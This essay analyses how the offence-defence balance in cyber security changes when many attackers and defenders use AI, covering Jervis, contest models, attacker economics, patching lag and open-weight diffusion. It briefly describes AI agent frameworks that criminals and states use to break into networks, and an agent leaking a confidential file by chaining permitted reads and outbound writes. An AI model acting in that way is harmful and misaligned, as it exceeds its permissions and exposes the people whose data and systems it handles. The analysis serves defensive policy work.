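# The offence-defence balance when many actors use AI

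## What the offence-defence balance is, and why it is usually stated for two sides

The offence-defence balance measures how much an attacker must spend to succeed, relative to what the defender spends. The offence has the advantage when a cheap attack can beat an expensive defence, and the defence has it when the attacker must outspend the defender several times over. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain arms races and the outbreak of wars, and analysts have since applied it to computer security and artificial intelligence (AI).

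Most of this work considers one attacker and one defender, a pair that the literature calls a dyad. This approach is harder to justify with AI, because states, firms, criminal gangs and lone hobbyists can all use similar models. Some of them also delegate attack or defence to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools and little human direction. A society like this contains a vast number of dyads. If the dyads were independent, the balance for the whole society could be found by adding up the balance in each one. If the actors affect one another, that sum may overstate the advantage of either attack or defence.

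### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked why states that want only to keep what they have so often end up arming against one another. Part of the answer is the security dilemma, in which one actor's measures for its own safety make others less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. It therefore threatened other countries whatever Britain intended. Inside a state, by contrast, Jervis noted that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except criminals.

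Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which he divides into a question about spending and a question about timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that can attack. The second is whether, given the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

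The cost of defence relative to attack determines whether an arms race dies down or escalates. Suppose fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack. If one state adds $100 million to its forces, its rival can restore its own safety with $50 million, and the first state then responds with $25 million. The increases keep shrinking, and their total stays below $200 million. If offsetting a dollar of attack instead takes $1.20, the rival responds to the same $100 million with $120 million, the first state adds $144 million, and the increases keep growing until the money runs out.

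The advantage of moving first matters most in a crisis. Before 1914 European governments believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation, so each had a reason to attack as soon as war seemed likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the governments had known this, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of invading.

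Jervis's other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. A fortress, for example, cannot be used to occupy a neighbour's land. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which complicated any invader's supply lines (and Russia's own, if it chose to invade). A state that relies on such measures becomes safer without making anyone else less safe. Many weapons are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they are used only when enemy aircraft come within range. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat of the interwar years, held that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Jervis thought this went too far, but conceded that in many cases no judgement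 is possible.

Jervis combines the two variables to describe four possible security worlds. The most dangerous is the one where offence has the advantage and cannot be distinguished from defence, because a peaceful state must then arm in the same way as an aggressor. Where defence has the advantage and can be distinguished from offence, peaceful states can recognise one another and relax.

It is less clear whether Jervis meant the balance to describe a pair of states or a whole period. Some of the evidence points firmly to pairs. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before the First World War, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The two countries had similar naval technology, but the result still depended on who attacked whom. Elsewhere Jervis followed historians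 who call entire eras offensive or defensive. In their account, fortresses gave defenders the advantage in the thirteenth century, and firearms ended that advantage at the end of the fifteenth. Such a statement is a rough average over many pairs that share a technology, so it is useful for some purposes but hides differences within a pair like the one Grey described.

### A ratio, a formula and the trouble with measuring

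Jervis's definitions leave a good deal to judgement. Critics of the theory used this to argue that scholars had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered the first objection by defining the balance as the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

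If a country's border forces cost $10 billion and its eastern neighbour would need forces worth $30 billion to seize territory, the ratio of attack cost to defence cost is 3, and the defender has a comfortable advantage. If new weapons cut the neighbour's cost to $8 billion, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the attacker has the advantage. A western neighbour, on the far side of a mountain range, might still need $60 billion, a ratio of 6. The country then has a different balance with each neighbour, and an average of the two would not describe the situation at either border.

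A ratio of this kind treats success as a threshold, when in practice a weaker attacker sometimes wins and a stronger one sometimes fails. Economists handle this with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from what each side invests. A simple version is

p = a / (a + k × d)

where p is the attacker's chance of success, a is what the attacker spends, d is what the defender spends, and k is the number of dollars of attack that one dollar of defence can hold to even odds. With k at 3 and a defender who spends $10 billion, an attacker who spends $30 billion has a chance of one half. Spending $10 billion gives a chance of one quarter, and $60 billion gives two thirds. If "success" means an even chance of it, k is simply Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio. The formula has the further merit that one can multiply p by the damage a successful attack would do and get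 an expected loss in money, which is something that can at least in principle be added up across a society. It also builds in an assumption that may be false, namely that doubling both budgets changes nothing; Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have shown that the advantage can shift as both sides invest more.

The complaint about measurement still stands, and history supports it. Governments misread the balance before 1914, and specialists did little better with the 1973 war in the Middle East. Early studies of that war concluded that new anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given the defence the advantage again. Prices seemed to support this conclusion. Jervis reported that a missile cost $20,000 and a tank half a million, so a defender who needed fewer than twenty-five missiles to stop each tank would spend less than the tank had cost. Further study of the war cast doubt on the conclusion,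 and Jervis could not reach a firm judgement about conventional weapons.

Glaser and Kaufmann replied that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measuring the balance. Their reply relies largely on their definition, which replaces a vague question about an era with one that military planners already try to answer, namely how large a force a particular attacker would need to take particular ground from a particular defender. Planners get such estimates wrong, sometimes badly, but they can still make them. Glaser and Kaufmann expected their approach to draw new criticism, and it does have a limitation, because the balance can be measured only once somebody has named an attacker, a defender and a goal. This largely explains why scholars usually state the balance for two sides.

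### Value and skill in cyber operations

The theory was next applied to computer networks. Attackers there look for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws they can use, and defenders try to install patches that remove those flaws before attackers can use them. Since an attacker needs only one open flaw and a defender has to close them all, many policymakers concluded that cyberspace favours the offence.

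Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, calls such sweeping claims misguided. Unlike Glaser and Kaufmann, she counts benefits as well as costs, comparing the value of an offensive operation minus its cost with the value of the defensive operation minus its cost. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If an attack costs $5 million and the defences against it cost $1 million, the ratio of 5 seems to favour the defence strongly, but the attack is still worthwhile for an attacker who values the result at $500 million. Slayton worked through the costs and benefits of a real operation, the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, and concluded that offensive advantages shrink when the target is physical infrastructure rather than an information network. For many purposes it is clearer to keep cost and value apart, using the cost ratio to judge how hard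 an attack is and the value to judge who will attempt it.

Slayton argues that the costs depend mainly on organisational skill, meaning how efficiently an organisation can create and manage complicated information technology. A gang may easily break into one hospital but fail to break into another that runs identical software, because only the second installs its patches on time. In a roundtable on the article hosted by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, one contributor restated the thesis as a claim that some kinds of offence have an advantage against some kinds of defence.

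The role of skill also makes Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive postures less clear. Slayton's policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) notes that attack and defence call for similar skills, so a military that trains its people on defence also keeps them ready for attack. She saw this as a reason to put defence first. But to a rival state, a large team of skilled defenders looks much like a large team of attackers.

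Of these authors, Slayton comes closest to saying that the balance must be assessed for particular pairs. She describes it as "defined in dyadic terms" and thinks it can be assessed only for specific organisational skills and technologies. Strictly, this requires assessing types of pair rather than individual pairs, since all attackers of a given skill who face defenders of a given skill, with the same technology, would share a balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is dyadic by definition, because it has a value only for a given attacker and defender. Neither position rules out adding pairs together afterwards, but both make it hard to defend a single verdict on "cyberspace".

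### The argument that society is the right unit

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) is about the security of networks of interacting AI agents. In a short passage on what it calls multipolarity, it argues that the two-sided comparison has become the wrong tool.

1. Offence-defence analyses in AI security compare one adversary's capabilities with another's.
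2. In decentralised AI ecosystems, power and risk lie with many actors, who differ in their incentives, their skill and the rules that constrain them.
3. Interactions among these actors produce harms to the whole system that exceed what any single adversary's advantage could produce.
4. Therefore analysts need a framework for society as a whole, one that examines how the collective capabilities of AI systems, access to them and the design of institutions shape common vulnerabilities and resilience (the ability to keep working under attack, recover quickly and learn from it).

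Premise 1 describes the literature fairly. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders stand to gain more from AI automation than attackers do. The usual question is which of two sides comes out ahead, with "the offence" and "the defence" each treated as a single contestant. This simplifies even more than a dyad does, because it merges every attacker in the world into one.

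Few people would dispute premise 2, but it does little to support the argument. A thousand different attackers and a thousand different defenders make a million dyads. Adding up a number for each takes more work, but the diversity of the actors doesn't make the sum wrong.

So the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, and the passage gives it little support beyond a citation to an earlier report on the malicious use of AI. Other parts of the paper offer more support. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that agents which are safe individually can make up an unsafe system. For example, permission to read a confidential file may be harmless, and so may permission to write to an outside address, but an agent that uses both in sequence can leak the file. Harm can also arise without an attacker, as when several heating and cooling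 controllers in one building, each working as designed, respond to one another and waste energy by swinging between hot and cold. These examples show that interaction can create harm that inspecting the parts would not reveal, but premise 3 is about how large that harm is compared with ordinary attacks by one party on another, which the examples don't establish.

Jervis had by then made a more general version of the case in *System Effects* (1997), which treated international politics as a system. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, explains that the elements of such a system are connected, so a change in one place produces changes elsewhere, and that the whole behaves differently from its parts. By this standard, even two sides produce a system effect, because each side's strategy depends on the other's. This dependence is central to the security dilemma. Monteiro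 lists the complications that a third player brings as a separate kind of effect. He also explains that good evidence about system effects is scarce because experiments change one thing at a time, which removes those effects.

The idea may be less new to economists. A review of *System Effects* in the journal *Emergence: Complexity and Organization* points out that economic models have long dealt with indirect effects. Even in a linear model, a change can push an actor one way at first and the opposite way once everyone else has adjusted. Anyone who has written down all the links can calculate both effects. If that is right, as it seems to be for many cases, the conclusion in step 4 is stronger than it needs to be. Analysts can keep the dyads and add the links between them. They need to treat society as a single unit only where the links are too many or too poorly understood to write down.

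### When the balances of pairs add up

A society-wide balance, in the sense of the total harm to be expected when all attackers and all defenders are considered together, would be easy to compute if pairs were all that mattered. For each attacker and each defender, multiply the chance of a successful attack by the damage it would do, and add up the results:

H = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that attacker i attacks defender j and succeeds, and Lᵢⱼ is the resulting loss. We can always write down this sum, but it gives the right answer only if each p and each L stays the same when something changes in another pair. That condition can fail in several ways.

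Attacks may not be independent. If ten firms each have a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million, the expected total loss is $1 million whether they fail separately or together. But the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the attacks are independent, and one in ten if the firms all run the same flawed program and fail together. The expected loss also rises if ten simultaneous failures do more damage than ten separate ones, for instance because no firm is left to take over the others' work.

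One defender's choices may affect others. Economists call such an effect an externality when the actor making the choice neither pays for it nor profits from it. For example, a researcher who reports a vulnerability so that the program's maker can fix it protects every user who installs the patch, while a supplier who neglects its own security exposes its customers. Adding up defenders' risks while holding each one fixed will undervalue the researcher's work and miss most of the harm from the supplier's neglect.

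Attackers may switch targets. The barred windows in Jervis's example may alarm only burglars, but still send them next door. Suppose two firms each have $1 million to lose and $30,000 of defences, and an attacker has $30,000 and time for a single attempt. With k set to 1 in the formula above, the attacker has an even chance of success against either firm and picks the first, for an expected loss of $500,000. The first firm then raises its defences to $90,000. Considering only that firm and the attacker, the chance of success drops to one quarter and the expected loss to $250,000, so the spending seems worthwhile. But the attacker can turn to the second firm, where the chance of success is still even. The expected loss across both firms therefore remains $500,000, and society gains nothing from the extra $60,000 of defences.

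Attackers may also share what they know. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find a vulnerability in a popular program and $1,000 to use it in an attack. Ten attackers who work alone spend a total of $1,010,000. If they share one discovery, they spend $110,000, or $11,000 each. The cost of attack falls by almost 90% for each pair of attacker and defender, even though the defenders have changed nothing. Estimates that assume each attacker works alone will therefore overstate the cost of attack.

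Alliances upset the sum as well, since a state that could hold off either of two neighbours may fall to both together.

Some attacks nonetheless come close to meeting all the conditions. A fraudster who sends the same message to millions of people at almost no cost has no reason to switch targets, because everyone is already a target, and one recipient's caution barely changes the risk to the next. In that case, adding up the dyads probably gives a fair estimate of the total. A gang that studies its victims, picks the weakest and buys its tools from other criminals fits the conditions much less well.

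## Unequal attackers and unequal defenders

Summing over all pairs of attackers and defenders is still valid when actors differ, but nobody can estimate the numbers for a million pairs, so analysts tend to use a typical attacker and a typical defender instead. If the actors differ enough in motive, skill and money, analysts who do this can entirely miss a large change in the danger.

### When an attack is worth launching

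An attack pays if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost:

p × G > C

Here p is still the attacker's chance of success, G is the value of success to the attacker, and C is the cost of the attempt. G may be much smaller than the victim's loss.

The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real economy. A country has 1,000 firms, and an attack on any of them succeeds 10% of the time. Ten firms are worth $1 million each to an attacker, 90 are worth $100,000 and 900 are worth $5,000. The expected gain from one attack is therefore $100,000, $10,000 or $500, depending on the target. If attackers try every worthwhile firm once, the results are:

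| Cost of one attack | Firms worth attacking | Expected successful attacks | Attackers' expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10 | 1 | $1 million |
| $5,000 | 100 | 10 | $1.9 million |
| $200 | 1,000 | 100 | $2.35 million |

An analyst who looked only at the average firm would overlook the 100 firms that are worth attacking when an attack costs $5,000. The average firm is worth $23,500, so an attack on it brings in $2,350 on average. The analyst would therefore expect no attacks at a cost of $20,000 or $5,000, and attacks on every firm at $200.

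Cheaper attacks also change who suffers. When the cost of an attack falls from $5,000 to $200, the number of victims grows tenfold and all the new ones are small, but the attackers' takings rise by less than a quarter. The harm to society may rise by more than that, because victims can lose far more than attackers gain. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe an extreme case, the WannaCry attack of 2017, which locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, but the victims paid only about $250,000.

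A defender can use the same rule to work out how much security it needs. Attacking a firm stops being profitable once the chance of success falls below C/G. If an attack costs $5,000, a firm worth $5,000 to an attacker needs no defences, since even certain success would bring no profit. If the cost falls to $200, the firm must keep the chance of success below 4%. It then needs a fair amount of security, even though it has changed nothing and its attackers may be no more skilful than before.

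Murphy and Stone start from this rule and argue that it leaves out some of what held attackers back before AI. One such deterrent is the fear of arrest, which we can add to the cost of an attack. In the example, suppose an attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid arrest and faces a 1% chance of it per attack. This adds $1,000 to each attempt, so the 900 small firms are not worth attacking even if the attack itself costs only $200. If the chance of arrest falls to 0.1%, the full cost drops to $300 and all 900 become worth attacking.

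The chance of identifying an attacker may well fall. Investigators identify attackers partly by the code they reuse, the hours they work and the way they name their files. An AI agent can write new code and work at any hour, and it may hold no information about the person who runs it. Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually, but think attackers will benefit first.

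The other omission is labour. Most attacks needed trained people at several steps, and there were far fewer such people than vulnerable companies. A gang with enough staff for twenty attacks a year will pick the twenty best targets, even if a hundred would be profitable. Because time spent attacking one firm left less for others, a sum that treated every profitable pair as a likely attack would have overstated the harm. As agents take over the work, attackers have less need to choose. The sum of the pairs may therefore become a better guide to the total for cheap attacks on ordinary firms, although that total will be higher.

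### What AI changes for different attackers

The rule also covers attackers who want something other than money, provided G stands for whatever they want. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted attackers into three tiers. The top tier held highly capable states with plenty of money and skill in both AI and hacking. The middle tier held other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised criminals, which were skilled but had fewer resources. The bottom tier held hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. The NCSC rated this tier as novices with opportunistic motives. It expected AI to help some tiers more than others.

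A state seeking intelligence or the ability to sabotage an enemy will sometimes spend far more on attacking a target than any criminal could recover from it. Making attacks cost more than they return therefore offers little protection to a defence ministry or a power grid, and cheaper attacks mainly let a state pursue more such targets at once. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that, in the near term, only highly capable states had the money, training data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced cyber operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open models.

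Criminal groups fit the rule most closely. The ransomware gang Conti, which locked victims' files and charged to unlock them, advertised jobs that required considerable training. Murphy and Stone take this as a sign that more staff would have meant more attacks. For a gang like that, AI mainly replaces employees. It can also increase the gain from each attack by finding the victim's files that are most valuable to steal or destroy.

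Ideological groups and lone amateurs had more trouble with skill. A hacktivist may attack a company because of whom it supplies or what it stands for, even if it has nothing worth stealing. An amateur may want status, amusement or a little money. Murphy and Stone point out that both once needed at least a basic knowledge of computer science, which takes a long time to acquire, whereas an AI model can now guide a beginner through reconnaissance and the use of standard hacking tools. AI probably reduces the effort of an attack proportionally most for these people, since most of that effort went into learning. Their attacks may still be clumsy, but there could be a great many of them.

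NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In the rule, most of the change is therefore in C.

The tiers have also begun to use the same tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, a framework for running AI agents that break into networks. Developers originally built such frameworks for organisations to test their own defences. When the frameworks run on cheap open models, or on closed models accessed through illegal resellers, the agents search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

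Two attackers who use the same tool aren't necessarily equally dangerous. The NCSC said that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be stealthier. A skilled state team could probably modify a framework to avoid detection, while a beginner is more likely to run it unchanged. Averaging the threat from both would overstate the danger the beginner poses to a well-monitored bank and understate the danger from the state team.

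### Defenders who lead and defenders who lag

Murphy and Stone divide defenders into "leading-edge" and "trailing-edge" organisations. Leading-edge organisations treat cyber risk as their own problem and can change their defences quickly. The large American technology companies are the main examples. Some of them run networks in which no employee or internal machine is trusted by default, and some pay researchers to find flaws in other companies' software. These companies still fail at times. Hackers affiliated with the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed Microsoft's "inadequate" security culture.

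Trailing organisations depend on old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 UK government survey to suggest how common such organisations are. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a proof of identity in addition to the password), and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a firm whose computers update themselves may be well patched without a written policy, and a corner shop counts as much as a bank in a percentage of businesses.

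Wealth and size do not guarantee that an organisation is well defended. Equifax, a large American credit agency, had an executive in charge of security, a staffed IT department and regular audits. On 6 March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, announced a serious vulnerability. The US Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, whose staff started patching immediately and finished within days, but they missed one old application.

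Chinese state hackers began their attack through it on 13 May, and Equifax did not shut it down until 30 July. By then they had taken records on about 148 million Americans. An audit several years earlier had found eight deficiencies in Equifax's patch management and recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company had not acted on that advice. Slayton thought this kind of organisational skill was decisive, and a comparison of budgets would not have shown that Equifax lacked it.

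Murphy and Stone's main argument is about how AI affects organisations like these, which spend little on security because they expect no serious attack. For most of them that expectation has been roughly right, because attackers had too few skilled people and too little to gain. A year without a damaging attack gives managers no reason to raise the next year's budget. Once AI lowers the cost of attack, brings in new attackers and makes them harder to identify, obscurity no longer protects a firm, and the firm may not raise its security budget until after an attack has harmed it.

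Murphy and Stone also argue that AI speeds up attacks on newly disclosed flaws. When a researcher reports a vulnerability and the maker publishes a fix, attackers learn from the announcement where to look. AI can turn that information into a working attack faster, find similar flaws nearby and search the internet for machines that still lack the patch. Murphy and Stone conclude that trailing organisations will need to fix flaws faster than today's best defenders do, and to run software that withstands attack better.

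Weak organisations may have escaped before because attackers deliberately held back, to avoid doing so much damage that a government would have to respond. If so, making attacks cheaper would not necessarily make them much more common. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers cannot predict the damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack caused widespread fuel shortages, apparently without intending to. The reply is convincing for amateurs who have no contact with one another, but less so for established gangs. As the same paper notes, governments such as Russia's put pressure on hackers at home when their attacks cause diplomatic trouble. A government can keep doing that as long as it knows who the hackers are.

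Another objection is that AI also helps defenders. For instance, it could help them prove mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw. Murphy and Stone accept this for well-equipped companies but expect only limited relief for the rest. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra investment by both sides tends to favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. Murphy and Stone similarly argue that an organisation that never invests doesn't reach the range where the defender benefits.

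Events since the paper appeared support the diagnosis better than the claim about speed. In November 2026, after reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, the NCSC added that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that established best practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen (quoted by Martin). If that remains true, catching up with today's good defenders would be enough for most organisations. A week later the agency asked for considerably more, as the end of this section describes.

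Murphy and Stone want trailing organisations to modernise and governments to encourage them. They prefer voluntary spending before an attack to emergency spending after one, and cite a study of American healthcare that linked proactive investment to better security. Their account also suggests why it is hard to get organisations to act early. Equifax already had a list of what to fix, and a direct competitor, Experian, had suffered a breach of similar size a few years before.

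### The argument that defence is harder to automate

Even a defender with money and good intentions may get less from AI than an attacker does. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued this in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026). He began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems".

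Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attackers get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails, and that automated tools do well with such signals. Defenders often have no such signal. A quiet week may mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder has gone unnoticed.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can retry a failed attack, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, so defenders cannot give AI as much autonomy as attackers can.

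*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists some of the obstacles for ordinary firms. Somebody has to approve the money to replace an old server, find a time when the system can go down for patching, and sign off a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. An AI product can propose all of these decisions but has no authority to make them.

Some defenders nonetheless automate very well. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed it before the affected version reached the public. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar experience on the British government's own networks, where Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot, found hundreds of potential security problems after the government extended it to live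 systems. By then, large software makers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update.

These successes all came in work where finding a flaw gives a defender nearly the same clear signal that it gives an attacker, and where a software maker can test a repair on a copy before any customer depends on it. Chismon's argument applies much more strongly to the later steps, when somebody has to install the repair on a hospital's or a factory's working machines. The dividing line seems to be whether a defender can check a change safely in advance or only in use. This reading is compatible with Chismon's advice to start with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and to judge others by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

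This also makes sense of an apparent contradiction within the NCSC. Six weeks after Chismon's post, the NCSC stated in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own or operate the environment and can monitor it, change it and define acceptable behaviour in it. But, as Martin reports, the review made this advantage conditional on clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption. Google can meet those conditions, but most trailing organisations currently can't, so AI may favour defenders like Google and not the trailing ones.

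When leading companies find and fix more flaws, everyone who installs the patches promptly becomes safer, but slower defenders face a longer list of published weaknesses that attackers can use AI to exploit sooner. Better automation at leading companies could therefore leave the slowest defenders worse off, at least for a while, even though no attacker has singled them out. The British government hopes to narrow the gap with Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks inside many organisations. The first phase has £60 million in funding.

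### How capabilities spread from leaders to followers

The remaining inequality is in access to the best AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as training a model gets cheaper. Training a program to recognise images at 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because hardware became cheaper and better algorithms needed less computing for the same result.

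"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" treats a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computing to train it, and assumes that the same spending buys more performance each year. More actors can therefore afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. Every actor, including the richest, can also do more with its existing budget, which the paper calls the performance effect.

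Suppose the cost of any given capability halves every year, and a leader spends $800 million on training while a follower spends $100 million. The follower can match the leader's current capabilities in three years, when their cost has fallen to an eighth. But by then the leader's $800 million buys what would have cost $6.4 billion at the start. The follower eventually gets every capability the leader has, but always three years later.

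Pilz and colleagues discuss several things that change the size of the lead. It widens when leaders increase their spending faster than others, as they have historically, and when they keep their algorithms secret. It narrows when there is a ceiling on useful performance. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by improving them. Leaders can also give up their lead by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run this open-weight model without paying to train it, and the developer cannot take it back.

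The lead matters for security because dangerous abilities should appear first in the leaders' models. Before those abilities spread, leaders could use the same models to find vulnerabilities and build defensive tools. This protects other people only if the leaders use the time for defence and share the results, and if the repairs reach users before attackers catch up. Defence also has to be feasible, and Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the offence so heavily that even superior models could not provide protection.

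Old vulnerabilities are a further problem. Once a model is good enough to break into an unpatched server, a better model adds little to the attack, and the leaders' better models don't protect the server unless somebody installs the patch. Their lead is mostly useful against flaws that nobody has found yet.

By late 2026, open-weight models were months behind the best proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the best proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

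General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, where the gap between open-weight and closed models looks wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index of cyber capabilities and found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. This is probably the better figure for defenders to plan with, but it may overstate their protection, since some attackers use closed models through illegal resellers instead of waiting for open-weight models to catch up.

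A lag of six or seven months is roughly 180 to 210 days. If leaders find a flaw on the first day and the software's maker needs 60 days to repair it, users have about 120 to 150 days to install the patch before an open model can find the same flaw. Equifax took 146 days from the public announcement to shut down its forgotten application, which is near the upper end of that range. With a lag of 93 days, users would have 33 days to install the patch.

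Even this is optimistic, because a published patch helps attackers locate the flaw. A model too weak to find a vulnerability may still exploit one that someone else has described. Murphy and Stone cite tests in which models, given the address of a vulnerable system and a short public description of the flaw, sometimes broke in without further human help. For many flaws, then, users have limited time to install a patch once it is published, however far behind the open models are.

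On 1 December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. If open-weight models lag by the usual amount, anyone will be able to download a model with comparable ability by about the middle of 2027. Most of the British businesses in the 2025 survey had no policy of installing patches even within two weeks.

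## Many independent attacks on one defended system

Even an organisation that installs every patch within hours has flaws that no patch fixes yet, and as attacks get cheaper, more people will look for them. If each attacker has a small chance of getting in and the attempts are independent, enough attackers will make a break-in almost certain. But defenders can also search harder for flaws and add protection, and under some conditions a little extra defence offsets a huge increase in the number of attackers.

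### When both sides invest more

Equal growth in both sides' spending tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain why with two simple models, one of an invasion and one of a search for software flaws.

Suppose a border has ten crossing points, at most one division from each side can fight at any of them, and each defending division can destroy two attacking ones. If each side has one division, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it puts a tenth of a division at every point. The attacker sends its whole division to a single point, loses a fifth of it and gets the rest through. If each side has two divisions, 1.2 divisions get through. If each has five, the defender can put half a division at every point, which is enough to destroy a full division, so nothing gets through.

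The software model works in much the same way. A program contains N vulnerabilities, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker wants zero days, which are vulnerabilities the defender doesn't know about. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, and neither exceeds N, the expected number of zero days is

S = A × (N − D) / N

If the software has ten vulnerabilities and each side uses one unit of effort, the attacker gets 0.9 zero days on average. The average rises to 2.5 when each side uses five units and falls back to 0.9 when each uses nine. At ten units, the defender has found every vulnerability. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs 1.1 units against a defender who uses one, 2 against a defender who uses five, and 10 against a defender who uses nine. The ratio of attack effort to defence effort therefore falls from 1.1 to 0.4 and then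 rises back to 1.1, although the software and the skill of both sides stay the same.

Garfinkel and Dafoe include only one attacker in this model, and they treat everyone who wants the flaws patched as one defender. The following numbers extend the model to more attackers and are only an illustration. A program has ten flaws, and each searcher, including the defender, finds any given flaw with probability x. A single attacker then holds a particular flaw that the defender has missed with probability x(1 − x), and holds at least one such flaw with probability

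1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10

With 20 attackers who search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a given flaw rises from x to 1 − (1 − x)^20. The results are:

| Chance of finding each flaw (x) | One attacker holds a zero day | At least one of 20 attackers does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 39% | 40% |

Extra attackers make a large difference when x is 10% and almost none when x is 95%. However many attackers there are, they can find a zero day only if the defender has missed one, which has a probability of 1 − x^10, or 40% when x is 95%.

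That ceiling is low because the program has only ten flaws, and real programs can have far more. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If those were 95% of the total, about 14 would remain, and twenty competent attackers would almost certainly find at least one. To have a 95% chance of finding all 285, Mozilla would need a 99.98% chance of finding each one.

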